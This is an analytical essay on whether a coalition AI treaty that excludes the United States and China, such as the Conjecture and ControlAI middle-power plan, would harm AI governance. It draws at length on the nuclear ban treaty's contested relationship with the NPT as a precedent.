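# Would an AI treaty without the United States and China harm AI governance?

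## What is a coalition treaty, and what harm is it said to do?

A coalition treaty on AI is a binding agreement that a group of states drafts and joins without the United States or China. Companies in those two countries, the AI superpowers, build most of the leading, or "frontier", AI models. The treaty would be written by middle powers such as Canada, Japan, Brazil or the United Kingdom, which have considerable economic or diplomatic influence but do not lead in frontier AI. Some researchers and campaigners want the middle powers to go first because the superpowers show little sign of agreeing on limits themselves. Critics think the attempt would leave AI governance in a worse state than if the middle powers had written nothing.

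### A treaty aimed at the superpowers

The most ambitious design, and the one critics have discussed the most, came in late 2025 from Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture, posted it as *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*.

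The case for a coalition treaty starts from the weakness of middle powers. A middle power cannot win a race to superintelligence and cannot, alone, make anyone else stop. It can side with one superpower and hope that this patron will still respect its sovereignty after gaining an unassailable lead, a bet called the "Vassal's Wager". It must also hope that the patron keeps control of what it builds. A middle power can do little about either, so the argument is that middle powers should combine to deter everyone, including the superpowers.

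Members would accept a verification framework, which limits AI training and research and provides for inspections to check compliance. The proposal uses an existing draft for this framework and adds measures to pressure outsiders to join, starting with trade. Members would restrict exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them, so that staying out is itself a disadvantage.

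The agreement would also penalize states for their conduct. It would set red lines in advance, each marking a more dangerous kind of AI research outside the framework, and attach a countermeasure to each. These would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. The penalties would be fixed beforehand so that outsiders know what will follow if they cross a line. All members would impose them together, so that any retaliation is spread across the coalition instead of falling on whichever member acted first.

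Members would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and in extreme cases could claim a right to use force against it in self-defence. This is a large legal step, because the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and lawyers disagree about how far that extends to imminent attacks. A training run in a data centre is very different from an actual or imminent armed attack. The proposal acknowledges that its measures depart from custom and justifies them by the stakes, which it takes to include human extinction.

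The agreement would take effect only when its signatories represent at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population. These thresholds are meant to make the coalition large enough for its actions to hurt, but still achievable without a superpower. Until they are met, members bear few burdens and avoid an early confrontation. The population threshold is harder to meet. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce more than a quarter of world output but have only about 9% of its people. Adding Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria would still leave them below 20%, while adding India would take them well above it. In practice, the coalition would need either India or a very wide membership.

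The authors expect the coalition to keep growing past the threshold, since each new member makes it more costly to stay outside the trading bloc. Eventually, each superpower could undercut the other by joining, and the last holdout would face isolation. They concede that this depends on timing, because a government that believes superintelligence is close may put up with any embargo for a chance at total victory.

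Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* is the most direct criticism of the project so far. Leicht praises the project's paper for its honesty about what success would take, but thinks this honesty reveals the plan's weakness. He calls the plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" and sees great rewards for any member that defects, which a superpower could offer to one country at a time.

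### Treaties that bind only their members

Under international law, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. Even the Conjecture and ControlAI agreement would not bind the United States without its consent, but it is coercive in the sense that it would oblige its members to penalise the United States for not following its rules. A members-only treaty does not penalise non-members. Its parties accept duties on their own territory, such as making AI companies report serious incidents.

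Supporters of this milder route rely on companies' desire for market access. Covi Franklin (2026) proposes that middle powers write mandatory rules, mainly on transparency and incident reporting, for every model and laboratory operating in their territory. He expects companies to comply in order to keep their customers, whatever the US and Chinese governments think. Some trade agreements already have the members-only form. A Chinese digest of a Lowy Institute article, Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), gives two examples: the digital economy agreement between Singapore and Australia, which has binding clauses on data flows, and the framework agreement to which the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is adding provisions on AI. A party that breaks such rules loses trade benefits, but it agreed to that penalty when it joined. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI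 also binds only its parties, but it is not a coalition treaty because the United States helped negotiate and signed it.

The two kinds overlap. Leicht points out that when a company must change how it develops a model to sell in a vital market, a rule about market entry is effectively a rule about development. A members-only treaty among a few small markets would trouble nobody in Washington, but one that put expensive duties on model developers across the European Union, Japan and India might look much like coercion to people there.

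### A treaty led by the superpowers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, cap the scale of AI training, and track AI chips to check each other's compliance. Scher and colleagues want both countries to lead because rivals could catch up quickly with a country that paused. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

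MIRI's draft agreement is at least as harsh on outsiders as the middle-power plan from Conjecture and ControlAI. It would deny non-parties advanced chips and ban imports of their AI services. It foresees sanctions against a state racing for superintelligence, then cyber operations, then the seizure or disabling of hardware. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it also acknowledges a right to narrow military operations where other methods fail. But a holdout from MIRI's agreement would face both superpowers and most of the chip supply chain, whereas under the middle-power plan the superpowers are the holdouts. An objection to coercion in general therefore applies to both plans, and a critic who rejects only the middle-power plan has to argue that coercion goes wrong when weaker states use it against stronger ones.

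The middle-power coalition could also lead to MIRI's agreement, since the middle-power proposal names MIRI's verification articles as the kind of framework it would push states into. MIRI's own plan requires both the United States and China to change their minds. In the scenario in MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), one superpower is fairly confident that superintelligence would be fatal and the other is doubtful enough to hesitate. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, now makes a case closer to MIRI's in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home and to build an agreement with other countries, with export controls and sanctions for outsiders. He does not mention going ahead without the United States. Another report, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered in July, recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United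 States and China.

### From text to binding rule

To make a treaty, negotiators first agree on a text. Many conferences work by consensus, so a text fails if any participating state formally objects. Part of the appeal of a coalition treaty is that states outside the negotiations have no such veto. A state that signs the treaty signals that it intends to join and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The treaty's duties bind the state only after it ratifies the treaty, or formally consents to it, usually following a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force, or takes legal effect, when a condition set in its text is met, such as the 20% rule in the middle-power plan. A state that has ratified a treaty in force is a party to it.

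Two nuclear treaties are the closest precedents for the dispute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) lets five states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) keep nuclear weapons for now, bars its other parties from getting them, and commits all parties to pursue disarmament. It has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. That draft is a sample AI treaty that borrows from the NPT.

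The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), or nuclear ban treaty, bans its parties from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It entered into force in 2021 with no nuclear-armed members.

Opponents of the nuclear ban accused it of weakening the NPT, and there are now several years of evidence on whether it did. The ban imposes no sanctions on states that stay out, so its record is a guide to members-only AI treaties but a much poorer guide to coercive ones.

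### Useless is not the same as harmful

Much of the criticism is about futility rather than harm. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, judge that middle powers acting individually cannot write binding treaties that constrain frontier laboratories. The columnist Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), considers smaller nations dangerously dependent already and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse. Even if both judgements are correct, a coalition treaty might do no harm, because the superpowers could ignore it and everyone else could forget it. Leicht makes the two complaints separately, arguing in one part of his essay that outside pressure on American AI development does not work and in another that it does harm.

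A treaty that achieves nothing does harm if it uses up effort that would have achieved something elsewhere, or if people mistake it for a solution. Even a treaty that protects its members' citizens quite well might provoke a superpower into doing something worse.

Whether a treaty does harm depends on how the world with it compares to the world without it. Comparing the world before and after the treaty can be badly misleading. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, and later lifted the order. No coalition treaty provoked the order, but if one had entered into force in May, many commentators would have called the order retaliation.

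People disagree about what would happen without a treaty. Middle powers have little binding domestic law on AI. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in twenty jurisdictions are in binding law, and that none of those jurisdictions outside the European Union legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Talks between the great powers have also produced little. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and, by Rachman's account, agreed nothing of significance. Supporters of a coalition see this as a slide into the Vassal's Wager and think there is not much to lose by trying a treaty. Leicht instead compares a treaty with an alternative in which middle powers and their AI safety advocates put the same energy into national AI strategy and defences against misuse. How much harm a treaty does depends heavily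 on which of these it would displace.

### Four charges, as claims that could be false

**Fragmentation** is the division of one subject among several uncoordinated sets of rules or bodies that may conflict. The claim is that a coalition treaty would add a competing set of AI rules, that states would pick whichever set suited them best (forum shopping), and that this would weaken some broader arrangement. Good evidence would be a state that cites the treaty to refuse a duty elsewhere, a state that stays out of a wider agreement it would otherwise have joined, or a pair of duties that no company can meet at once. Counting overlapping texts is not enough to establish the claim. The full claim comes from the nuclear debate. The closest claim about AI is milder and concerns regional trade rules, where Huxiu notes that fragmented standards may raise the cost of compliance.

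The **antagonism** claim is that the treaty would lead the United States or China to punish its members, or to harden against AI agreements generally, beyond what either would have done anyway. Confirming this would take a penalty that officials explicitly link to the treaty, or a change in a superpower's position that earlier trends do not explain. The claim applies far more to coercive treaties than to members-only ones. Leicht has made it about AI directly, and he argues that the damage begins before any treaty exists. In his view, safety organisations have already made international agreements harder to get by announcing that they meant to constrain the United States through foreign laws and treaties, and the Conjecture and ControlAI plan would cause offence merely by becoming prominent. If he is right, the 20% threshold protects members from paying for sanctions too early but does not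 prevent the offence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also predicts an American reaction to even a carefully framed middle-power effort, but it is discussing industrial cooperation.

**Lost attention** is the claim that a coalition treaty would take scarce diplomats, experts and money away from inclusive forums, meaning bodies open to both superpowers, such as the UN dialogue on AI or the G20, and that those forums would achieve less as a result. Proving this requires showing both that officials left an inclusive forum to work on the treaty and that the forum could have produced something if they had stayed. Leicht makes a related argument about the AI safety movement, whose talent, funding and credibility he considers limited. He would move these resources to national policy and does not suggest sending them to the UN. The charge about diplomats comes mainly from disputes over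 other treaties.

**False reassurance** is a belief that a danger is being handled, caused by a measure that does not handle it. The claim here is that a treaty makes the public or officials less worried about frontier AI, and that they therefore demand or do less about it. Both steps need evidence. A poll showing calmer voters after a signing ceremony would support only the first, and would be little evidence of false reassurance if the treaty had in fact made them safer. Members-only treaties are more likely to have this effect, since they can be complete and well run while development in the United States and China continues as before. Neither Leicht nor Brookings makes this charge against a coalition AI treaty. Critics have long made it against disarmament pacts without enforcement, usually citing the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of national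 policy. To apply it to AI, a critic would have to find people who worried less because of a treaty, and then identify something they would otherwise have done.

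## How was the nuclear ban supposed to weaken the NPT, and what did its supporters answer?

The nuclear ban came out of frustration with the NPT. By the 2010s, many states without nuclear weapons had concluded that the NPT's five nuclear powers were not keeping the promise of disarmament in Article VI. They turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. It voted in late 2016 to open talks, and on 7 July 2017 a conference of 124 states adopted the ban treaty by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. By March 2026 the ban treaty had 95 signatories and 74 ratifications, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

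The United States, the United Kingdom and France issued a joint statement on the day of the vote. Sanders-Zakre (2017), in *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*, reports that they dismissed a "purported ban" that would not bring about "the elimination of a single nuclear weapon", because it ignored the security concerns that lead states to rely on deterrence. The political scientists Sagan and Valentino, in *The nuclear weapons ban treaty*, quote another part of the statement, in which the three governments said that they would never join, that their legal obligations had not changed, and that they would reject any claim that the treaty contributed to customary international law (unwritten law based on what states do and accept as binding).

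Most of that is a complaint that the ban would be futile. The UK government made the accusation of harm more plainly a day later in its *UK statement on treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons*, which warns that the ban "risks undermining and weakening" the NPT. *The nuclear weapons ban treaty and the non-proliferation regime* (2018) ranks this among the most serious charges against the ban. The two complaints are compatible, since the ban could damage the NPT through the states that join it, but a critic who makes both has to explain what those states would do differently because of the ban.

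Switzerland and Sweden looked into this in unusual detail because both had voted for the treaty and then had to decide whether to join. An interdepartmental group wrote Switzerland's review, the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Bericht der Arbeitsgruppe zur Analyse des UNO-Kernwaffenverbotsvertrags* (2018). One diplomat, Lars-Erik Lundin, wrote Sweden's, *Utredning av konsekvenserna av ett svenskt tillträde till konventionen* (2019). Both reviews advised against joining, and both governments followed the advice (Swiss Federal Council, *The Federal Council decides not to sign the Treaty on the Prohibition*, 2018; AFP, *Sweden says not signing UN nuclear treaty*, 2019).

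Neither review is neutral. Both countries valued military cooperation with NATO members, and much of their case against joining was about that cooperation rather than the NPT. In *Swiss and Swedish Inquiries on the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, the non-proliferation analyst Andrea Berger remarks that the first half of the Swiss report reads like the work of NPT diplomats and the second half like that of defence officials. *The Swedish TPNW inquiry*, by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), quotes Swedish scholars who objected that Lundin reported the opinions of some 200 people but said little about their reasons. His forecasts therefore deserve less weight than his reading of the treaty text, which anyone can check.

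### Sheltering in an easier treaty

In *A nuclear weapons ban should first do no harm to the NPT* (2017), Adam Mount and Richard Nephew, two American arms control specialists, made the forum-shopping charge before the talks began. They saw the danger in a short, rhetorical ban with no inspections. NPT members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state that leaves the NPT to avoid them invites suspicion, sanctions and perhaps attack. But if it also belonged to a ban without inspections, it could leave the NPT and point to its promise never to own nuclear weapons. Governments that already thought the NPT unfair might accept this, and the backlash would be milder. Inspectors would lose access, and neighbours who could no longer be sure of the state's intentions might start their own weapons programmes.

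Mount and Nephew worried about how North Korea and Iran might use the ban. North Korea, which had voted for the UN resolution that opened the talks, might join and present itself as a nuclear power that was disarming at its own pace and needed no inspectors in the meantime. Iran might leave the NPT if the 2015 nuclear deal collapsed, then claim that joining the ban, together with a reported religious ruling by its Supreme Leader, was enough assurance that it would not build nuclear weapons.

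The negotiators soon agreed to include safeguards, because a treaty without them would look like a loophole for states that wanted to leave the NPT (Giorgou 2018, *Safeguards Provisions in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*). Article 3 of the ban requires each party without nuclear weapons to keep the safeguards it already has, and to conclude a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA if it has none. So an Iranian government that left the NPT and pointed to the ban would be citing another treaty that requires inspections. It could leave the ban as well, but Article 17 requires 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, and a state at war when the notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. A state in both treaties therefore needs longer to escape inspection lawfully than a state in the NPT alone.

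North Korea is a harder case because Article 4 allows a nuclear-armed state to join first and disarm afterwards. The state need not start negotiating a safeguards agreement until it has carried out its disarmament plan, so Mount and Nephew were right that it could go without IAEA safeguards for a while. But it must take every weapon out of operational status at once, submit a plan for verified destruction within 60 days and complete the destruction by a deadline that the other parties set. A government that wants to keep its arsenal would therefore gain little from joining. Neither North Korea nor Iran had signed by March 2026.

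The final text still has gaps. Mount and Nephew had asked that only NPT members in good standing be able to join the ban, and that any party the IAEA found in breach of its NPT duties automatically lose its standing. The negotiators adopted neither idea, and Lundin objects that a state can leave the NPT and remain in the ban. IKFF, a Swedish women's peace organisation, published a reply to him from ICAN's side, *Report for the Swedish Parliament on Swedish Accession to the TPNW*, which answers that no other disarmament or non-proliferation treaty requires NPT membership either. The regional treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones support this answer. Several of them contain the same promise never to acquire the bomb, and hardly anyone regards them as a way to escape the NPT.

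More troubling in practice, the usual safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state stays in the NPT. A state that left would need a new agreement, but Article 3 gives no timetable for replacing the old one, and the ban has no body that could punish a party for refusing. Article 3 thus removes the legal excuse that Mount and Nephew feared, but a government could break the ban too, and friendly governments could choose to overlook it.

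That last possibility depends on politics, and the ban seems a small part of it. Tytti Erästö's *The NPT and the TPNW*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites a Norwegian legal study which found that ratifying the ban "by no means alters the requirements for withdrawal from the NPT". Erästö thinks a state that did leave would probably have stronger motives, such as anger at the lack of disarmament or a threat to its survival. The charge holds only if the ban would make leaving noticeably easier for a state that was already tempted.

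Some critics worry instead that American allies might seek nuclear weapons. In a debate with Ritchie over what would follow if the ban discredited nuclear deterrence, Matthew Harries argued that American promises of nuclear protection have done much to keep allies from wanting their own bombs (Ritchie and Harries 2017, *The Real “Problem” With a Ban Treaty?*). If those promises lost credibility, a country such as Japan or South Korea might reconsider. Erästö replies that this argument assumes the ban would influence the United States, one of its fiercest opponents, more than it would influence American allies. It also assumes the ban would strongly affect nuclear powers, which the three powers said in their statement it could not do.

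### Safeguards at an old standard

The dispute over safeguards concerns two levels of inspection. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a model from the early 1970s, a state declares all its nuclear material and inspectors check that none of it goes missing. Inspectors who mostly count declared material can easily miss a secret plant, as Iraq's hidden programme showed. In the 1990s the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared activity. The protocol is voluntary, though 134 countries had it in force when Erästö wrote.

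Article 3 of the ban obliges parties to maintain, "at a minimum", their "safeguards obligations in force at the time of entry into force of this Treaty". It does not mention the protocol. What a state owes depends on where it starts:

| Where the state starts | What it owes under the NPT | What it owes under the nuclear ban |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | The comprehensive agreement; the protocol is an optional extra | Both, for as long as it stays in the ban |
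| Comprehensive agreement only | The comprehensive agreement | The same; it may add the protocol if it wishes |
| No comprehensive agreement | A safeguards agreement with the IAEA | A comprehensive agreement, in force within 18 months of joining |
| Gives up nuclear weapons after July 2017 | A safeguards agreement, unless it is one of the five recognised nuclear powers | An agreement that also gives credible assurance that it has no undeclared material or activities |

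Joining the ban would not reduce a state's inspection duties, whether or not it already has the Additional Protocol. The NPT leaves the protocol optional, but a state that already has it would be required to keep it after joining the ban. A state without it, such as Brazil, would owe the same inspections as before.

The wording of Article 3 is ambiguous about which safeguards a state must keep. Its second paragraph counts deadlines from the treaty's entry into force "for that State Party", but its first paragraph leaves out those words. Read literally, the first paragraph protects only the safeguards that a state had on 22 January 2021, when the treaty took effect. A state that adopted the protocol in 2023 and joined the ban in 2024 could then argue that it was free to drop the protocol. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Update on the report of the working group analysing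 the Treaty* (2024) instead uses the date of each state's own ratification, which fits the article's purpose better.

Critics nevertheless described the treaty as a retreat on safeguards. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) complained that the first draft would erase almost 20 years of progress. The negotiators then heavily revised the safeguards language, but American officials still called the result "a step backwards on nonproliferation verification" in an April 2018 paper quoted in Arms Control Law's *Friend or Foe* (2018). Taken literally, this is wrong about the final text, which forbids parties to weaken their existing safeguards commitments. The Swiss reviewers of 2024 found that parties to the ban are more tightly bound to their safeguards agreements than other NPT members are.

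A subtler version of the charge is more convincing. The ban was written in 2017 but accepts a standard from the early 1970s, which could help governments that want to avoid the protocol. They could argue that the older agreement is good enough because 122 states had just endorsed it. Lundin reports that at least one prominent supporter was already calling the ban a new standard, and he points out that the ban requires less of states that never had nuclear weapons than of states that gave them up.

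The negotiators left the protocol out deliberately. Sanders-Zakre reports that Sweden and Switzerland asked for a reference to it, but Brazil objected to making a voluntary instrument compulsory. Berger, who sat in on the talks, says Brazil belonged to a core group of states whose wishes counted for more than others', and thinks the parties are very unlikely to reopen the matter. The Swiss group of 2018 called the omission one of the treaty's greatest weaknesses and a missed opportunity.

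The ban missed a chance to make the Additional Protocol compulsory, but that alone did not weaken the NPT. The NPT's members had failed to do so for two decades, so the gap would exist without the ban. Erästö even sees a small gain, because the ban specifies a type of safeguards agreement and the NPT does not. The ban would weaken safeguards if a government that was about to accept the protocol turned it down and cited the ban's Article 3 as the reason. This could happen, but Article 3 provides little basis for such a refusal because it expressly allows parties to accept further safeguards.

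### Which treaty prevails

When a new treaty overlaps with an older one, negotiators often add a savings clause, an article on how the new treaty relates to its parties' other duties. Mount and Nephew wanted a strong one, stating that nothing in the ban superseded or altered any party's obligations under the NPT. The ban's savings clause, Article 18, is weaker. It protects duties under existing agreements only "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". This implies that parties should follow the ban when an older duty conflicts with it, which led to the complaint, quoted by SIPRI, that the clause "subordinates the NPT to the ban treaty".

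For this to matter, the NPT must contain a duty that a member of the ban could not perform, and it is difficult to find one. The NPT obliges states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and so does the ban. Both treaties require safeguards, and the ban shares the aim of the NPT's duty to negotiate on disarmament. The NPT lets five states keep their weapons for now, but a state does not breach the treaty by declining to use that permission. As Arms Control Law observes, the NPT also allows members to supply the five powers with material for weapons, which the ban forbids. A uranium exporter that joined the ban would lose customers but would not breach the NPT.

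The general law of treaties further limits any conflict between the ban and the NPT. If two states belong to both treaties, the later one can prevail over the earlier, but the NPT still governs relations between a member of the ban and a state that belongs only to the NPT. So Mexico, for example, could not use the ban's Article 18 to escape an NPT duty it owed the United States, even if the two treaties conflicted. The American Society of International Law's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* concludes that basic legal analysis does not support the claim that the ban undermines the NPT.

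In practice, Article 18 matters for military alliances. A NATO member that helps to plan nuclear operations or keeps American bombs on its soil would have to stop if it joined the ban. The Dutch delegation gave its NATO obligations as one reason for voting no. Berger notes that for some leading supporters, this incompatibility was the ban's purpose. The Swiss reviewers of 2018 were similarly concerned that joining would stop Switzerland from openly placing itself under an ally's nuclear protection if it were attacked. These are serious objections for those countries, but the conflict is with nuclear alliances, which the NPT does not require any country to join.

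Supporters say the ban is not only compatible with the NPT but carries out its Article VI, and the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Ban Treaty* credits the ban with helping all NPT members meet their obligation under that article. Article VI commits "each of the Parties" to negotiate in good faith on "effective measures", so the duty falls on Mexico and Austria as well as on the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. States without weapons can fairly say that they were doing their part by negotiating the ban. It is much less clear whether a ban that no nuclear-armed state accepts is an effective measure, and Erästö leaves that judgement to hindsight. Even if the ban proves ineffective, supporters could still be right that it does not legally conflict with the NPT.

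After an American letter in 2020 called the ban dangerous to the NPT, KSAT, a Texas broadcaster, quoted Beatrice Fihn, then ICAN's director, as replying that there was "no way you can undermine the Nonproliferation Treaty by banning nuclear weapons". Her claim was too strong, because governments can damage a treaty while sharing its aims, for example by ceasing to care whether its conferences succeed.

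Lundin's concern about Article VI is of this kind. He fears that members of the ban will push a stricter reading of the disarmament duty than the nuclear powers accept, and that the dispute will weaken support for the NPT's other two purposes, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and giving members controlled access to civil nuclear energy. Article 8 of the ban also allows its members to adopt further measures, including additional protocols. Switzerland tried and failed to keep this power out of the treaty. A protocol could create the conflict with the NPT that the present text avoids, but the ban's members would first have to choose to write one.

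### Does the ban divide the NPT's members?

The NPT's members hold a review conference about every five years. It works by consensus, so bad feeling between members can prevent agreement. Before the 2017 talks, Japan warned that negotiating without the nuclear powers would "only deepen the schism and division", both between the nuclear powers and states without nuclear weapons and among the latter (quoted in Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2017). The nuclear powers also predicted that consensus would be harder to reach at later review conferences.

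The Swiss group of 2018 described two ways the ban could weaken the NPT. Governments that had joined the ban might cite its complete prohibition as the higher standard and reject the softer language on which NPT members used to compromise. The ban's regular meetings could also duplicate the NPT's review process, with one group of states doing its serious disarmament work without the nuclear powers. The group did not predict that either would happen. It thought the outcome would depend mainly on whether some states used the ban against the NPT.

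Supporters answer that division within the NPT led to the ban, not the other way round. Replying to Sagan and Valentino, who had called the ban divisive, Ritchie (2017) described it as a symptom of "deep and growing division" within the NPT. The order of events supports him, since states had complained for years about the slow pace of disarmament before they asked for a ban. Even the sceptical Swiss reviewers accepted that polarisation had been increasing for some time. Erästö likewise traces the ban to a crisis of legitimacy caused by neglect of Article VI.

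Ritchie's argument refutes the idea that the ban broke up a harmonious NPT, but it does not show that the ban made no difference. The ban could have resulted from existing divisions and still deepened them. The right comparison is between a divided NPT with the ban and a divided NPT without it.

The NPT might have been worse off without the ban. Mount and Nephew mention "whispers" that some states could leave the NPT in protest at the lack of disarmament. The ban may have helped to keep those states in by giving them another way to express their anger. It may also have convinced them that they no longer needed to compromise at NPT conferences. The ban's articles don't show which effect is larger.

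If everyone could foresee that the nuclear powers would boycott the talks and resent the outcome, then their resentment is one of the effects of going ahead with the ban. Supporters could reply that the nuclear powers caused the division themselves by boycotting. That may be fair as a matter of blame, but it does not show that going ahead was harmless.

The ban's members have said clearly that they do not intend to weaken the NPT. An observer quoted in Exchange Monitor's *U.S.: Nuke Ban Could Undermine NPT* said there was general agreement during the talks that the treaty should not undermine the NPT, and the treaty's preamble calls the NPT the cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation. In 2022 the parties issued a declaration at their first meeting, in Vienna. The Swiss reviewers of 2024 treated it as evidence that nobody was questioning the NPT's central place, and noted that the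 ban's members describe themselves as fully bound by the NPT. What these governments did at NPT conferences is better evidence than their declarations. It also reassured the reviewers, who concluded that the fear of undermining the NPT "has not been borne out".

### Work that the ban displaced

The British government preferred gradual disarmament by consensus to the ban. It wanted to bring into force the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear test explosions, and to negotiate a treaty ending the production of material for bombs. On this view, the ban drew attention away from steps the nuclear powers might actually take.

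But these steps had stalled long before anyone began to negotiate the ban. The test-ban treaty dates from 1996 and is still not in force, and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs describes a decades-long deadlock over the treaty on bomb material. The diplomats who wrote the ban, from countries such as Austria and Mexico, could have done little about either treaty even with more time. The test-ban treaty still lacks ratifications from the United States and China, among others.

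Sagan and Valentino argue that the campaign for a ban missed a chance to reduce the harm nuclear weapons do to people and the environment. The campaign grew out of concern about these humanitarian effects, including contaminated production sites, accidents and the possible climatic effects of a nuclear war. They think governments could have agreed on much of this, since no state wants a nuclear accident or a poisoned landscape on its own soil. The United States alone spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on cleaning up after its weapons programme, with an estimated total bill of $347 billion, and Sagan and Valentino judge that most other nuclear powers are far behind it on safety and environmental protection. But once the campaign settled on prohibition, these subjects were reduced to a short article on helping victims and restoring contaminated land, in a treaty that no nuclear power has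 joined.

This is the strongest of the distraction arguments because it names particular work that the same people had been doing and then largely dropped. It is weaker in claiming that the work would have succeeded. Sagan and Valentino give good reasons why nuclear powers should want safer weapons and cleaner sites, but they give no example of a nuclear power that was ready to accept commitments on either at the request of states without nuclear weapons. Russia or Pakistan might have seen questions about the security of its warheads as spying.

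They also argue that outlawing possession makes it impossible to discuss how a state could use nuclear weapons lawfully. American guidance already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and the movement could have pressed other nuclear powers to adopt the same rule. This argument overstates the ban's reach, because, as they themselves insist, the ban does not bind states that have not joined. American lawyers and officers can still debate targeting, and other governments can still urge restraint on Russia and China. Campaigners who want to stigmatise the weapons altogether may no longer be willing to join that debate, but losing their participation is a smaller harm than making the debate impossible.

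Sagan and Valentino's last argument draws on research into tax evasion, drinking and saving energy, which found that people follow a rule more readily when they expect others like them to follow it. Every nuclear power can see that no other nuclear power obeys the ban, so they argue that the ban might weaken the older norm of disarming step by step. But research on individuals may not apply well to nuclear states, and a government could ignore the ban and still notice whether its rivals were cutting their arsenals under other agreements. In the Ritchie and Harries exchange, Nick Ritchie cites the end of the slave trade and of colonialism as cases in which states accepted norms they had at first resisted. Those changes took generations, and he cites only norms that succeeded.

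Ritchie cites a study by the UN's disarmament research institute and a Norwegian think tank, which found that if a ban failed, disarmament would be in much the same state as it already was. This assumes that a failed ban would do no harm. Harries replied that the ban's supporters had put off the hardest question, how rival states could check that each was really disarming, until after the prohibition. How much harm the delay did depends on whether anyone would otherwise have been working on that question, and there was little demand for an answer while the nuclear powers were modernising their arsenals.

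## Did the NPT weaken after the nuclear ban, and was the ban the cause?

The NPT is politically weaker than it was in July 2017, when 122 states adopted the nuclear ban. Its members have failed to agree on a final document at both review conferences held since then. But the first conference broke down over Ukraine and the second over Iran. No member has left the NPT, and states that joined the ban have not cut back inspections. If the ban did harm the NPT, the damage was slower and harder to see than the ban's critics predicted.

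### No state has left for the ban

The most dramatic prediction was that a state would quit the NPT and shelter in the easier treaty. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives the NPT 191 parties in May 2026, as many as before the ban. At the end of 2025 only India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Sudan were outside it, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), and none of the five had signed the ban. All 74 parties to the ban were therefore also bound by the NPT. (Norwegian People's Aid supports the ban, and Austria helped pay for its monitor, but anyone can check its counts against public lists.)

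South Sudan has no nuclear weapons and votes for the ban in the General Assembly, but it has never joined the NPT, so it has no NPT duty to accept inspections. Contrary to the critics' scenario, joining the ban would commit it to inspections, under a safeguards agreement that it would have to bring into force within 18 months.

Before the ban, it looked as though Egypt might leave the NPT. It was angry that a promised conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction had never met, and Arab states had threatened to leave over the issue. Michael Hamel-Green's *The Nuclear Ban Treaty and 2018 Disarmament Forums* (2018) found no signs of withdrawal in governments' statements at an NPT preparatory meeting nine months after the ban was adopted, and Egypt was urging every state to stay. Egypt has since observed a meeting of the ban's members but had not signed the ban by the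 end of 2025.

Iran is a harder test, because Mount and Nephew had feared that it would leave the NPT and join the ban if the 2015 nuclear deal collapsed. The deal did collapse, and the United States and Israel later attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards. Iran stayed in the NPT, and although it votes for the ban, it had not signed it by March 2026. But it has resisted inspectors. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and at the 2026 conference the American delegate accused it of refusing the agency access and information. A government that can obstruct inspectors while in the NPT has little need to use another treaty as cover.

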